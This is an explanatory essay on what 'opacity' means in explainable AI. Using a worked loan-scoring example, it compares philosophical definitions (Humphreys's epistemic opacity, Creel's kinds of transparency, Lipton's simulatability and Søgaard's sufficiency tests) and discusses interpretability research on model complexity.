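# What "opacity" means in explainable AI: complexity, access to the inference, design, unreliable patterns and missing causes

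## What is being called opaque: the model, its training, its outputs and the world it describes

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or live with their decisions. It exists because computer scientists, philosophers, doctors and lawyers complain that these systems are opaque, or that they are black boxes. They use these terms for many different things. Usually they mean roughly what *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes, which is that people can see a model's inputs and outputs but not why it turns one into the other.

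The complaint is odd if taken literally, because some models are open to inspection. In early November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the internal numbers, or weights, of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion of them. Reading them at one a second would take nearly 89,000 years, but none of them is secret, and anyone with enough disk space can download them all. Anyone with enough hardware can also run the model and record every multiplication.

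The developers of such a system know even more, since they also have the training data and their own design decisions. In a conference talk, *AI3SD Video*, the philosopher William McNeill (2022) found it puzzling that leading designers call their systems in some sense inexplicable when we know everything that goes on inside a neural network. In a companion *AI3SD Video*, McNeill drew a comparison with neuroscientists, who often think that explaining something the brain does means describing the mechanism underneath it. By that standard, the designers of a neural network should already have their explanation, because they have complete access to the mechanism.

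The same situation arises in law. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) examines how injured people might prove that an AI system caused their harm. It observes that even experts who have the source code, the trained parameters and all the datasets find it difficult or impossible to understand how these combine into a decision. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people who look inside these systems see "vast matrices of billions of numbers", and that it isn't obvious how those numbers carry out the system's tasks.

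Something other than access is missing in these cases. *On the opacity of deep neural networks*, a philosophical paper, concedes that in a sense such networks "are not opaque at all". To see in what other senses they could be opaque, one needs some idea of how a model is made.

### From data to a trained model

An ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. In machine learning, as Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, explain, the creators specify only how an algorithm learns to make predictions. A very small case is enough to show the parts. Imagine a lender that estimates each applicant's risk of default with this formula:

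p = 0.27 + 0.10m − 0.10h

The lender is invented, and so are its numbers. Here p is the estimated probability that the applicant will fail to repay, m is the number of payments the applicant has missed in the past, and h is 1 if the applicant has a landline telephone and 0 otherwise. The lender refuses anyone whose p is above 0.30. An applicant with one missed payment and no landline gets 0.27 + 0.10 − 0 = 0.37, and therefore a refusal. A neighbour with the same missed payment and a landline gets 0.27, and the loan. (The formula is crude. Eight missed payments and no landline give a "probability" of 1.07, and a real lender would pick a formula that stays between 0 and 1.)

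Suppose that the three numbers in the formula came out of training. The lender began with records of old loans. Each record pairs the values of m and h for one borrower with a label, 1 if that borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid. The lender's staff decided on the general shape of the formula, a constant plus some multiple of m plus some multiple of h, and left the three numbers blank. Those blanks are the model's parameters. (In a neural network most of the parameters are called weights.)

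Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe how a learning algorithm fills in the parameters. It needs a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the label, commonly as the squared difference. For a past borrower with one missed payment and no landline, the finished formula predicts 0.37. If that borrower defaulted, the loss is (1 − 0.37)², or about 0.40; if the borrower repaid, it is (0 − 0.37)², or about 0.14. The algorithm starts from some initial parameters and changes them step by step to reduce the average loss over the records. The staff then test the result on records they had held back. They use it if it predicts those records well; otherwise they change the settings and train again.

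After training, the trained model is a fixed function from inputs to outputs. Stein and Raidl prefer to call it the prediction function, since scientists already use "model" for their representations of nature. An output is the value the function gives for a single input, such as 0.37 for the refused applicant. The refusal also depends on the cut-off of 0.30, which the lender's managers set as a policy and did not derive from the data.

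The lender's formula is a linear model. Each input has a fixed weight, so one more missed payment adds 0.10 to the risk regardless of the other inputs. A decision tree uses a series of questions instead, and the lender's decisions happen to fit a very small one. The first question is whether the applicant has a landline. Applicants without one are refused after a single missed payment, and applicants with one are refused after two. The tree and the formula refuse exactly the same people, but the tree doesn't give a figure for the risk.

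A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. In the simplest kind of network, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The lender's formula is the sum inside one such neuron, with weights of 0.10 and −0.10 and a constant of 0.27. A large network repeats this arithmetic an enormous number of times. Talk of black boxes is strange largely because a schoolchild could do any one of these steps.

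Most people who work with these three families of model rank their readability in the same order. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025), a review for physicists, scores machine-learning methods for readability on a scale of one to five. Linear regression gets 5, decision trees get 4 and neural networks get 1. The scores are the reviewers' judgements, not measurements, and apply to typical members of each family. Wetzel and colleagues add that methods combining many small trees lose some of the readability, and Beisbart and Räz vouch only for the readability of small trees.

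### What explainable AI sets out to do

Researchers take two main routes. One is to use a model that people can read from the start. This is easy for the lender, whose model needs only three numbers, but harder for a language model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes one attempt. The researchers trained small language models while forcing the great majority of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For several simple tasks, they then cut the model down to the smallest part that could still perform the task. One task was to end a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. The part they found for this task had two neurons and a handful of channels. It detects which mark came first and copies that mark to the end. This part could do the task on its own,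 and the model failed when the researchers deleted the part's few connections.

That is about as complete as an account of a piece of network behaviour can be. However, the accompanying paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), reports that sparser weights make a model less capable as well as easier to read. It also reports that the method had trouble beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has tens of thousands of times as many parameters.

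The other route is post hoc explanation, in which developers build the model however they like and then use a separate method to explain its outputs. One such method, a saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that mattered most for its classification. Another fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one. If the lender replaced its formula with a large network, an analyst could feed the network many slightly altered copies of the refused application and fit a short linear formula to its outputs. The formula would describe how the network responds to applicants much like this one, but the network itself might compute nothing like it. Wetzel and colleagues warn that such simple models can be highly unreliable as explanations of the original because the two work differently inside.

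Many researchers try to work out what the parts of an ordinary trained network do, an approach known as mechanistic interpretability, but sources differ on which of the two routes it belongs to. OpenAI classifies this work as post hoc analysis. Beisbart and Räz, following the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, reserve "post hoc" for techniques that study inputs and outputs without answering how the model works, so under their definition the same research would belong with the search for transparency.

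Mechanistic work may yet make the puzzle less serious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata disputes the long-held view among its practitioners that most neurons in a language model respond to a jumble of unrelated things. From preliminary audits of one open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, but presents all of this as a working hypothesis and admits that the percentage depends on what counts as a single job. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report supporting evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part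 1*. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

These numbers are striking if they hold up, but they are mostly about parts, and the experts in the liability paper could not work out how the parts combine. Shone and Dunlap themselves found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, even though those neurons tend to be related to the fact. A complete account of a large network is still some way off. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, and that over the past year it has turned towards work that should help safety sooner.

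### Five questions from a refused applicant

The applicant with the score of 0.37 has much less to go on than the lender's staff. This matters, because according to *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) a system is never opaque in itself, only opaque to some particular person or other agent, and different people need different explanations. Yet even one person with one refusal letter may want to know several things:

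1. Is the model too big to follow?
2. Why did I get this result?
3. Who made it this way, and is somebody hiding it from me?
4. Does the pattern still hold?
5. Would getting a landline make me less likely to default?

Writers on machine learning have treated each of these as a question about opacity. Philosophers wrote about size first. Paul Humphreys called computer simulations epistemically opaque because they involve more computational steps than a person can follow in a reasonable time, and others have applied the idea to neural networks. The applicant's request for a reason matches a much-quoted remark by Jenna Burrell that people on the receiving end of an algorithm rarely have a concrete sense of "how or why a particular classification has been arrived at".

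The abstract of Burrell's *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* distinguishes opacity due to deliberate concealment by companies and states, opacity due to the public's technical illiteracy, and opacity that arises from machine learning itself and the scale at which people apply it. Amodei, by contrast, calls generative AI opaque in a way that ordinary software is not, because its makers set the conditions of training but no person wrote the resulting mechanisms. Amodei borrows a phrase from Anthropic's Chris Olah to describe such systems as "grown more than they are built".

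The question about the pattern concerns the lender's customers rather than its computer. The old loans may date from years when having a landline was associated with a settled household, and it may be associated with something else today. Wetzel and colleagues count it as opacity when people do not understand how a model's components relate to the real-world features it tracks. Doboszewski and Elder report that the philosopher Emily Sullivan uses the term "external opacity" in connection with external validity, roughly whether a finding holds outside the setting that produced it.

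The word "opacity" fits the landline question least well, because that question is about how installing a telephone would affect a borrower's finances rather than about the model. Still, causal questions like this come up in discussions of opacity. Beisbart and Räz note that Lipton lists support for causal inference among the goals that interpretability can serve. Amodei, in a passage on the consequences of opacity, complains that the patterns AI finds in DNA and protein data often give biologists no insight.

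The applicant's questions are therefore about at least four objects: the trained model, the training that produced it, one output, and the world of borrowers and telephones. A printout of the parameters describes only the trained model. Training can stay puzzling even to people who watch all of it, which Stein and Raidl call learning opacity. One of their examples is benign overfitting, in which a network fits its training data almost perfectly, including the errors, and still predicts new cases well.

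Writers can easily change which object they are calling opaque without noticing. Stein and Raidl contrast learning opacity with prediction opacity. Their abstract says that we do not know the reasons for predictions, while their introduction says that we do not know which real-world patterns the prediction function encodes. The applicant could have a full answer to either question and no answer to the other. Some writers guard against this confusion by specifying what they mean. *Data over dialogue* (2025), which is about doctors and patients, notes that opacity takes various forms and states which one it will mean from then on.

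Writers often don't announce what they are calling opaque. Sullivan (2022) introduces a medical model called deep patient, which predicts schizophrenia, severe diabetes and other conditions more accurately than its competitors, and remarks that "with this increased accuracy comes increased opacity". Sullivan goes on to make a particular argument about such models, but a reader who stopped at that sentence could take "opacity" to be about the size of the model, the reason it flagged one patient, or its connection to the disease.

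## Epistemic opacity: Humphreys's definition and how far it fits machine learning

The best-known philosophical definition of opacity comes from work on computer simulation. In a simulation, scientists write equations for how something such as the atmosphere changes over time, and a computer works out the consequences step by step, usually because nobody can solve the equations on paper. In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, Paul Humphreys held that in many simulations the relation between the first state and the last is epistemically opaque because "most steps in the process are not open to direct ..." (quoted in Beisbart 2021, *Opacity thought through*).

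Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, turned this remark into a general definition: a process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of that process. He was replying to the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys argued that computers push humans away from the centre of science. Before the 1940s, theoretical scientists could not hand the steps from theory to application over to a machine and lose sight of some of them. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, takes up the same worry about machine learning and examines how far such systems really displace scientists.

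### The parts of the definition

Humphreys's definition applies to processes, which take time. He insists that code in a file becomes a simulation only when it runs. By the same reasoning, the downloadable weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro are not a process, but training them and computing an output from them are. A person could know everything relevant about one of these processes and little about the other.

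The definition makes opacity relative to an agent X and a time t. The lender's formula is opaque to the refused applicant today, but it will not be tomorrow if the lender prints it on the letter. The word "all" makes the definition strict, since one unknown element is enough to make a process opaque. Humphreys leaves readers to define partial and full opacity, and *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (San Pedro, 2020) defends the idea that opacity comes in degrees. Without degrees, we cannot use the definition to call one network more opaque than another when both contain something unknown.

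The two remaining terms, "know" and "epistemically relevant", are the source of most of the difficulty. Beisbart asks whether X must know merely that the elements exist, or also what they do in the computation, what their inputs and outputs are, or whether their results are correct. Humphreys says in a footnote that what counts as epistemically relevant depends on the kind of process, and he offers two comparisons. One mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention. Philosophers have also long disagreed about whether users of a scientific instrument must know what happens inside it before they can trust what it displays.

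### Essential opacity

The 2009 paper adds a stronger notion that is not in the book. A process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if knowledge of every relevant element is "impossible, given the nature of X". The formula is not essentially opaque to the applicant, who could learn it by reading three numbers. Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand so many computations.

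How strong this is depends on what "impossible" means. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, consider several readings. If only contradictions were impossible, nothing would be essentially opaque, because someone could inspect every step of a simulation without contradiction. Defining impossibility by the essence of human beings would require an account of essences, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle. Defining it by the laws of physics would require choosing a physical theory. Durán and Formanek settle for a common-sense reading, in which X is a human being with finite time, space and mental capacity. This fits Humphreys's emphasis on what people can do in practice.

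On this reading, new mathematics can remove opacity. Humphreys says that if someone found an exact solution to equations that now need a simulation, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. The simulation would still have just as many steps, but nobody would have to go through them.

According to Durán and Formanek, Julian Newman doubts that opacity is essential and blames it on poor software engineering. In his view, programmers who build software from well-separated modules can find and correct its errors. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering also produces opacity, because it deliberately hides details that the machine needs but the programmer doesn't. Newman's remedy also helps less with neural networks, because training sets the weights and no programmer divides them into modules with known functions.

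### Three cases

Suppose the lender applies its formula to ten million applicants and adds up the results to estimate how many would default. Each applicant takes two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction, plus one more addition to the running total, which makes fifty million operations in all. A clerk who did one a second without stopping would need about nineteen months. If every operation is a relevant element, the process is opaque to everyone at the lender, because nobody there knows, for example, the running total after applicant 4,017,332. With a billion applicants the clerk would need 158 years, so the process would be essentially opaque to any single human working by hand.

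Yet anyone who has read the formula knows what the computer is doing. It scores each applicant and adds up the scores. If those two stages are the relevant elements, the calculation is not opaque at all. There is also a shortcut, because the total must equal 0.27 times the number of applicants, plus 0.10 times their combined missed payments, minus 0.10 times the number of landlines.

The second case is a simulation in which researchers used HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, to predict a rise in average sea level of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Beisbart uses this model to pose a dilemma for Humphreys. If scientists divide the run into large pieces, such as the state of the simulated world at each date, the pieces are plainly relevant, but there are few of them and scientists can read their results in the output. If they divide it into single additions, there are far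 too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Humphreys had admitted in 2004 that leaving out details can improve understanding. With either division, the simulation may not be opaque in Humphreys's sense.

The third case is a small network that classifies photographs, with a log of every multiplication it performs on one of them. Creel considers a similar case in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Given the input and the weights, a person could trace the responses of all the neurons in a smaller network, layer by layer, and so predict the classification. An engineer who did this would know every arithmetical element of the process, so by the strictest division it would not be opaque to them. But Creel points out that it could still be unclear why the network classified the image successfully, or how much each neuron contributed.

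So if the elements are single operations, the definition classifies the lender's sum as opaque but not the network. Most people would want the opposite result. To get it, one has to count other things as relevant, such as what each neuron responds to, or why a certain pattern of responses leads to a certain label. Humphreys's definition allows this but doesn't require it, so the result depends largely on what "relevant" means. Beisbart objects to letting each investigator's aims decide what is relevant, because a process would then be transparent to anyone who took no interest in its elements.

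Philosophers who apply the definition to machine learning do not always settle which elements are relevant. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, note that training adjusts too many weights for anyone to monitor and that it is very hard to tell which patterns a model uses. They conclude that such models have a high degree of epistemic opacity, and quote Humphreys's definition. Later they explain opacity as typically not understanding why a model makes one prediction and not another. Weights, patterns and reasons for a prediction are three different candidates for the relevant elements, and the engineer with the log has the weights but may lack the other two.

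### Three attempts to repair it

Durán and Formanek try to say which elements matter. They treat the process as a justification, an argument with premises, steps and a conclusion, and take the steps to be the relevant elements. On their account, to know the steps X must be able to access them, which is difficult if the computer generates and discards them too quickly. X must also be able to survey them, which means checking them all in a finite time. The idea of surveying comes from debates about mathematical proof, especially about the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. Its first proof needed a computer to check more than a thousand configurations.

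Their final wording is slightly off. They write that a process is opaque when X "doesn't have access to and can't survey all of the steps". Taken literally, this requires both failures, so a huge network would not be opaque to somebody with a complete log of it. Their argument shows they mean that either failure is enough, since they say that a person with full access would in most cases still be unable to check everything.

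They illustrate the idea with a program that only prints "hello world". Running it is not opaque to someone who knows how the processor's circuits work and writes the program in machine code, because that person can justify every step. The person does not have to go through the inside of each circuit every time. Someone who already understands the component that adds two digits may take its result as justified. What counts as a step therefore depends on what X already knows.

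Beisbart grants that this escapes the dilemma, because nobody can check a whole climate simulation by hand, however one divides it. But the definition now describes a problem modellers have long known as verification, which is making sure that a program solves its equations correctly. They deal with it by testing the program on problems with known solutions.

Beisbart's other objection is that someone could have all the knowledge the definition asks for and still lack understanding. In a thought experiment, a super-scientist called Susan knows every computation in a simulation and has checked them all. She may know that a variable exceeded 1 at some step, and know the values of all the variables one step earlier, without grasping which of those values were responsible. She may also be unable to tell what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong.

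The objection is even more damaging in machine learning. As Beisbart observes, the justification inside a simulation is conditional. It establishes that the result follows from the model's equations and starting state, and scientists care about this because the equations express what they believe about the climate. A check of every step in a trained model establishes only that the output follows from the input and the parameters. The refused applicant has no reason to doubt that 0.27 + 0.10 makes 0.37. Durán and Formanek have made Humphreys's definition clearer, but it fits machine learning no better than before. (Their further argument, that scientists may trust a reliable simulation without surveying it, concerns trust and leaves the definition as it is.)

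In *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022) divide an algorithm into its input, procedure and output, and call it opaque to a person who lacks a justification for at least one of them. Their example is a neural network that recognises faces. A user may not know which images the developers trained it on, or may not understand the operations in its hidden layers, such as convolution, which slides a small pattern of weights across an image. Or the user may know that two photographs show the same person when the network classifies them as different people.

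They also put the definition into logical notation, where Oₓ means that algorithm x is opaque:

Oₓ if and only if ¬Kφ₁ or ¬□φ₂ or ¬Bφ₃

Here φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ stand for the input, procedure and output, and ¬ means "not". K means that the person knows the input data, □ that the person has evidence for the procedure, and B that the person believes the output. All three are defined using possible worlds, the ways things might be as far as the person can tell. The person knows the data if the data are present in every world. Having evidence for the procedure requires a body of evidence that picks out only worlds containing the procedure. Belief requires the output to be true in every world left after the person has combined the evidence as far as it is consistent. One of their models has four worlds. The output is true in all of them, and one body of evidence picks out exactly the three that contain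 the procedure, but the data are missing from one world. The person therefore believes the output and has evidence for the procedure but does not know the input, so the algorithm is opaque.

Separating the three components is useful, but the conditions give odd results in some cases. A formula with three numbers becomes opaque to an applicant who merely refuses to believe the score of 0.37. "Input" also changes meaning. In the general definition it is whatever the algorithm receives, but in the example it has to do with the training images, which the network does not receive when somebody uses it. An engineer who knows those images, knows what a convolution is and agrees with the verdict meets every condition in the example, but might still have no idea how the network tells two faces apart.

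Creel's proposal handles this engineer better. Creel treats opacity as a lack of transparency and distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it actually ran on one occasion, with its particular hardware and data. Creel argues that a person can have any one of them without the others, and each can fail in its own way:

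- Climate modellers patch their programs with fixes that have no basis in theory, until nobody can say exactly which algorithm the whole program follows.
- Cosmologists ran the same calculation in two standard software packages and discovered coding errors that their field had not noticed.
- Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of telescopes that hang from balloons, and corrupt the data. Reading the code would never reveal this.

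Creel also disagrees with Humphreys about what causes opacity. Humphreys stressed speed, and suggested in 2004 that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a human to examine each step. Creel replies that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet people understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. If a long computation were slowed down, examining it would take longer than a human lifetime. Even someone who finished might not see how the steps work together to produce the result.

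In these terms, the log gives the engineer most of what there is to know about the run and, for a small network, a good deal about the structure, but the engineer still lacks functional transparency. Creel distinguishes in a footnote between two algorithms in a machine learning system. Developers know the algorithm that guides the learning, since they chose it, but not the one the network has learned.

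### Symptoms and diagnosis

*In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart 2026) starts from complaints about opacity, whereas all these revisions start from a definition. Beisbart collects statements about the opacity of machine learning from working scientists and from people who comment on the field. The common complaint is that scientists find it hard to gain certain kinds of knowledge about these models. For example, they struggle to predict accurately what a model will do.

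Beisbart then compares these difficulties with the symptoms of a disease and treats Humphreys's notion as a proposed diagnosis. A diagnosis can go wrong in two ways. The patient may not have the disease, or may have it and be suffering from something else. So Beisbart asks both whether epistemic opacity in Humphreys's sense applies to machine learning and whether it accounts for what people complain of. The answer is that it does apply to some forms of machine learning, and is a cause of the complaints, but only a partial one. Another partial cause is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models. (Beisbart leaves open whether "opacity" should name the symptoms or one important cause.)

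The three cases support using Humphreys's notion this way rather than as a definition of everything people mean by opacity. The lender's sum has a vast number of steps but no symptoms, because one short sentence can describe it at a higher level. The small network with the log has symptoms even though its steps are few enough to read. Size alone can still do harm, since nobody can read the steps of a large network.

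A remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg, included in Humphreys's paper, illustrates what a higher-level description is. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of tape, and nobody could find the temperature or the turbulence in it. Physicists use those concepts to describe very many molecules at once. The quotation-mark circuit that OpenAI's researchers found can also be described at a higher level, in a single sentence.

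Simulations start with an advantage over machine learning. Beisbart's 2021 paper distinguishes three levels at which a simulation's result can be explained. At the physical level, electrons move through circuits. At the computational level, the machine multiplies and adds. At the representational level, in a climate simulation, a simulated ocean and atmosphere develop from a starting state according to the equations. Beisbart thinks the first two explanations are beyond any human, but scientists can know the third because they chose the starting state and the equations and can test whether the program solves them properly. Understanding is harder, because it includes being able to say how the simulated sea level would change if the model treated clouds differently.

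Most trained models lack that third level. Buijsman and Durán note that machine-learning models contain no explicit representations of physical quantities, though they make a partial exception for networks that model the brain. A climate simulation and a large network can therefore be equally opaque in Humphreys's sense, even though only the simulation comes with a description in terms of oceans and clouds. The network's lack of higher-level descriptions explains this difference, which Humphreys's notion cannot capture.

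The two causes also call for different responses. If models are opaque because human abilities are limited, people can only use smaller models or give up on following the large ones. If the cause is a lack of descriptions, researchers may be able to supply those descriptions, and Beisbart's word "currently" allows for that. Cammarata's audits of single neurons would be progress of this kind if they are correct.

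### Opaque to whom?

Humphreys's definition seems to require saying to whom a model is opaque, which people who call models opaque rarely do. In a post on a philosophy blog, *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) applied the notion to large language models. One reader asked whether cars, televisions and refrigerators were opaque too, having no idea how any of them worked. Schliesser answered that this kind of opacity is relative to the responsible agent, so it depends on the circumstances. Another reader thought that what mattered was whether the relevant experts could work out why a device had failed, and that a layperson's ignorance didn't matter.

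Under the 2009 definition, the refrigerator is opaque to the first reader, but not essentially opaque, because that reader could take a course in refrigeration. The replies reasonably restrict X to a responsible person or an expert, but the definition does not include that restriction.

Opacity is relative to a person, but calling a system opaque can still tell us something about the system. Similarly, whether a boulder is too heavy depends on who is lifting it, but a ten-tonne boulder is too heavy for any human to lift without equipment. Beisbart suggests that when no person is specified, "opaque" means opaque to a human being or a scientist of average ability. *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon* (Boge and Grünke, 2019) separates fundamental opacity from contingent kinds, and Beisbart reports that its definition of the fundamental kind generalises over agents.

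The philosopher Paul Teller argued that the mathematicians who proved the four-colour theorem did survey all the configurations, with the help of a computer. If Teller is right, what is impossible "given the nature of X" depends on which tools X may use. A model that nobody can follow unaided today may become easier to follow with better tools, even if neither the model nor human nature changes.

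Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that accounts in Humphreys's tradition cannot explain some instances of opacity in simulations and machine learning, because these instances do not arise from anybody's limitations and would remain even if those limitations were removed. Such cases would be hard to describe in Humphreys's terms, since his definition is about what X knows and always leaves room for a better-informed X to whom the same process would not be opaque. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, takes the opposite view and treats opacity as a condition of particular people facing particular processes. For Greif, opacity is essential only so far as those people have no realistic way past their limits. Greif adds that there is often no common standard for what counts as relevant, so two people of equal ability may still disagree about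 whether a model is opaque.

This leaves some room for claims about systems as such, if the speaker specifies which people and tools the claim covers. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, discusses the claim that many widely used AI applications are epistemically opaque "to us". The claim is about the applications if "us" means everyone, including the developers with all their instruments. But if "us" means the people who use them, the refused applicant might be able to say as much about a formula with three numbers.

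## Complexity: models too large to follow

People who call a model opaque often mean that it is too complex, but they seldom specify which kind of complexity they mean. Wetzel and colleagues point out that the complaint depends on the meaning of "simple". People could be referring to at least four properties of a model.

The most obvious is the number of parameters, which is three for the lender's formula and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Another is nonlinearity. In the formula every missed payment adds the same 0.10, but in the decision tree a second one changes nothing for an applicant without a landline. Models also differ in whether they use continuous values. The formula's score can land anywhere on a scale, while the tree gives only a yes or a no. Finally, some models contain internal quantities that have no assigned meaning. The letters m and h stand for things the lender can look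 up, but a neuron in the middle of a network produces a number that only other neurons use. (Stein and Raidl use "complexity" for something else again, the sensitivity and feedback of a system that changes over time, and they apply it to training rather than to the trained model.)

### Stepping through a model

Lipton (2016) suggests in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate all of it at once. That person should be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction "in *reasonable* time". Lipton calls this property simulatability. The lender's formula is simulatable because the refused applicant can redo the sum in a few seconds.

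Lipton notes that simulatability could depend on either the size of the whole model or the length of one calculation, and a large model can have short calculations. A decision tree that asks every applicant twenty yes-or-no questions can have more than a million endpoints. A clerk can easily follow the one path that applies to a single applicant, but nobody could contemplate the whole tree. Lipton also concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human cognition is so limited that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since four orders of magnitude is the difference between a minute and a week.

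On this definition, no family of models is transparent by nature. Lipton thinks a linear model with very many inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Adding one property at a time

Anders Søgaard asked which properties are enough on their own to make a model inference-opaque, meaning that experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, an input yields its output. Søgaard points out that if opacity has several causes, we can't test for them by removing one property from a neural network and checking whether people can then understand it. A book that is hard because of both its subject and its long sentences will still be hard after an editor shortens the sentences.

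So Søgaard works in the other direction. He starts from a model that people generally consider transparent, adds one property, and asks whether the result is opaque. If it is, that property is sufficient for opacity. (These are thought experiments, and Søgaard judges the outcomes himself.)

His starting points are a small decision tree and a small naive Bayes classifier. The classifier learns how common each feature is in each class and multiplies the probabilities, which is easy to follow in a small example. Suppose that classes 1 and 0 are equally common, and that 90% of the objects in class 1 are boxes but only 50% of those in class 0. For a box, the classifier compares 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and assigns it to class 1.

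Size is sufficient for inference-opacity. A naive Bayes classifier for film reviews, for example, weighs positive words against negative ones. If a fifty-word review has four positive words and two negative ones, a person can explain the verdict by saying that these four outweigh those two. In a review twice as long, it might be eight against four, and as reviews grow, the lists become too long for anyone to hold in short-term memory. People would also lose track of a tree with thousands of nested questions. Søgaard argues that in many problems there is no small set of parameters that matter, so a patient reader could not pick them out by going through the parameters one by one, even though naive Bayes treats each word separately.

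Even small trees may be a less clean starting point than he assumes. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) reports that a path through a decision tree can contain any amount of redundancy. The lender's tree already has some. It checks for a landline before refusing an applicant with no landline and two missed payments, but the lender refuses everybody with two missed payments, so the landline made no difference. Anyone can spot this in such a small tree, but finding it in a deep one would take an algorithm, so size is again the problem.

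Continuous values do not by themselves make a model opaque. Naive Bayes runs on probabilities, and small versions of it are transparent. A rule for people "taller than six feet and older than fifteen" is no harder to understand, even though its continuous quantities are not probabilities, so familiarity with probabilities is probably not the only reason people can follow such models.

Nor does nonlinearity, according to Søgaard, since small trees are nonlinear and transparent. The most common nonlinear step in a neural network is a threshold, and people know thresholds from income tax, where a different rate applies above a certain income. He chains two of them together:

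if x > 30, then f(x) = 3x + 4; otherwise f(x) = x

if f(x) > 15, then g(x) = 4f(x) + 3; otherwise g(x) = x

When x is 10, it exceeds neither threshold and the result is 10. When x is 20, it exceeds only the second, and the result is 83. When x is 40, it exceeds both, so f is 124 and g, the final result, is 499. In general, the result is x for values up to 15, 4x + 3 for values above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 for values above 30. A much longer chain would be hard to trace, but Søgaard attributes the difficulty to its length, which is a matter of size.

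This last step is too hasty. Without the thresholds, the length of the chain would not make the model opaque. "Multiply by 3 and add 4, then multiply by 4 and add 3" always comes to 12x + 19, and a million such steps would also reduce to one multiplication and one addition. Thresholds prevent this reduction because each one can divide the inputs into more ranges with their own formulas. So nonlinearity may not be sufficient for opacity, but it can determine whether a long calculation has a short equivalent.

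Søgaard considers the objection that the properties cause opacity in combination. He replies that many networks lack one or another of them, and that some have no nonlinear functions. That doesn't help much here, since a purely linear network collapses just as the chain does. He also replies that he has found no small inference-opaque model in the literature.

The last candidate is internal quantities without an assigned meaning. Søgaard compares them to the combined variables that scientists routinely use, such as mass, which is the product of volume and density. A small decision tree that tests mass is still transparent. Mass is a slightly too easy example, because it has a name and a place in physics. A better one is the lender's formula rewritten as p = 0.27 + 0.10q, where q is the number of missed payments minus the number of landlines. Bankers don't use q, and it has no particular meaning,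 but the formula is as easy to follow as before. If q combined hundreds of inputs, its size would again make it hard to grasp.

Søgaard finds that size is the only one of these four properties sufficient for inference-opacity. He also tests a fifth property, training that depends on the order of the data, which affects how well people can explain where the parameters came from. He has no proof that no other property would be sufficient, but he hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque.

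### A formula with ten thousand terms

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a longer one that has 10,000 terms, one for each fact in an applicant's file. Each term is still a weight multiplied by a fact. A clerk who did one multiplication or addition a second would need about five and a half hours to score one applicant. That fits within a working day, but few people would call it a reasonable amount of time.

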